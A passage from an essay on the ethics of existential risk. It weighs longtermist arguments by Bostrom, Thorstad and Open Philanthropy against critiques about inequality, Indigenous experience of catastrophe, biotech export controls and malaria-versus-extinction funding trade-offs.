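Bostrom's calculation assumes that it is bad in itself if people who would have had good lives are never born. Many philosophers instead accept an asymmetry: we have a reason not to create miserable people but no corresponding reason to create happy ones. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that Jeff McMahan's account of why extinction seems the worst outcome lacks a crucial step closely connected with rejecting this asymmetry. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it would cause. On that view, extinction would still be terrible,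 but inequality among its victims would matter again.

Most people do not share Parfit's judgement at first. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes a survey in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues gave 1,251 British people versions of his comparison, with 80% of humanity dying instead of 99%. In the basic version, about 23% thought the greater difference was between 80% dying and everyone dying. When the researchers told people to assume that survivors would build a much better world, 77% thought so. People's answers seem to depend partly on how good they expect the future to be.

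Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts that future people count but questions the size of the gain. In his simplest model, each century has the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r* in total. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the gain is:

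*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one extra century, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards. That is still an enormous benefit, but a project that reduces the risk by a tiny fraction might do less good than work on poverty.

The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century now but will eventually fall to 0.01%. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only about three centuries if it lasts 20. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. The longtermist case depends heavily on whether it will, which is hard to judge from history.

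Some longtermists also think that catastrophes with survivors deserve as much attention as extinction. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, argued in 2015 that such catastrophes are much more likely and that civilisation might not fully recover from one. If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, the chance of a disaster with survivors is 1%, and one in 100 such disasters permanently ruins the future, then both kinds of catastrophe are equally likely to destroy humanity's long-term prospects. That gives longtermists a reason to fund measures such as food reserves, which would help poor people even if humanity were never close to extinction.

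### Whose values shape the field?

In their chapter *Democratising Risk* (2024, first released as a paper in 2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines three views: longtermism; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being; and transhumanism, which favours using technology to create beings with longer and better lives than ours. Few people hold all three. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

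Values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived sustainably and equally for a billion years but made no major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Someone who values equality more than technology might consider that future a success. Researchers also choose the probabilities used in expected-value calculations, and Cremer and Kemp worry that these calculations can make personal judgements look objective.

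They point out that much of the money comes from billionaires and that most researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from arguments about which futures are best, and to let a much wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. Public deliberation is also incomplete, because future people cannot take part. But Cremer and Kemp's criticism is strong where researchers advise governments, because people who would bear the consequences have a claim to be consulted. Separating the two kinds of study would also help readers who reject longtermism to use the field's estimates of deaths.

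Kellis (2025) goes further in the editorial *Existential Health Care Ethics*, accusing some longtermists of work that perpetuates inequality, neocolonialism and harmful eugenics. Kellis cites other critics for this charge and doesn't describe a particular project. A 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, provides a clearer example. Beckstead tentatively suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Many longtermists would reject that conclusion, but it shows how concern for the distant future can favour people in rich countries.

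### Peoples whose world has already ended

Some Indigenous writers object to treating global catastrophe as something that has yet to happen. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argues that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia, after losing their land, their relatives and much of their way of life.

Death estimates support this objection. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million Indigenous people in the Americas had died by 1600, roughly 10% of humanity. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an analysis of historical epidemics, puts deaths in 1520 alone at 10.3% of the world's population. That seems too high for a single year, and it relies on the assumption that records missed many deaths. Even so, on Koch's estimate, colonisation meets the strict 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, yet Sundaram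 and Mani leave it off their short list of such events.

A people that lost nine in ten of its members might never recover its language or land. Bostrom once described the worst disasters so far as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", but that may be true only for the species as a whole. A longtermist could correctly reply that extinction would destroy every surviving people too, but it doesn't follow that only the survival of the species matters. If the loss of a whole people is a distinct harm, comparisons of risk should record it separately from the number of deaths.

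### When the two aims coincide, and when they conflict

Armitage argues in *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* that public health and the study of existential risk share the same aims, and in practice they often do. In Madhav and colleagues' model, the age-standardised death rate from respiratory pandemics is 7.0 per 10,000 people a year in sub-Saharan Africa and 1.5 in the North Atlantic region. Preventing pandemics would therefore probably help people in sub-Saharan Africa most, even though COVID-19 killed a smaller share of them.

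Reducing inequality might also make catastrophes less likely, since it is plausible, though unproven, that unequal societies are more fragile. In 2014, Safa Motesharrei and colleagues built a simple model of a society in which a wealthy elite keeps consuming while workers starve, and the society collapses. But much of that result follows from the model's assumptions. Europe became steadily more unequal for most of the years from 1300 to 1800 without collapsing, and studies of inequality and COVID-19 deaths have mixed results.

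The aims conflict over controls on biotechnology. The Australia Group, whose members are mostly rich countries, coordinates export controls on dangerous pathogens and on equipment that could help make biological weapons, including some fermenters, which vaccine factories also use. For decades, many developing countries have complained that such controls keep useful technology from them. Looser controls might help Africa make its own vaccines but could also help someone make a weapon. Exporting countries can reduce the conflict by licensing sales to inspected factories, though the checks take time and rich countries still decide who passes.

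The conflict is sharper when priorities compete for the same money. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes prevent a death for roughly $5,000, so $100 million would save about 20,000 people, mostly young African children. Suppose the same money could instead cut the risk of extinction this century by one in a million. The table leaves out any long-term effects of saving the children.

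| Who counts | Malaria programme | Extinction project |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 20,000 lives | 8,200 lives |
| Future people too, if extinction risk stays at 20% a century and each century is worth 10 billion lives | 20,000 lives | 50,000 lives |
| Future people too, if 10¹⁶ could be born | 20,000 lives | 10 billion lives |

Giving extra weight to the worse off could reverse the result in the second row, but no reasonable weight could reverse it in the third. The one-in-a-million figure is also invented, and no evaluation could show whether a real project had achieved it or only a thousandth of it.

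Governments therefore have good reason to rank most measures by their effect on people who are alive or will be born soon, with some extra weight for the worst off. They could keep a separate budget for the few threats that might end humanity, so that neither poor people nor future generations would depend entirely on one very uncertain calculation. Deciding the size of that budget would require moral as well as scientific judgment.
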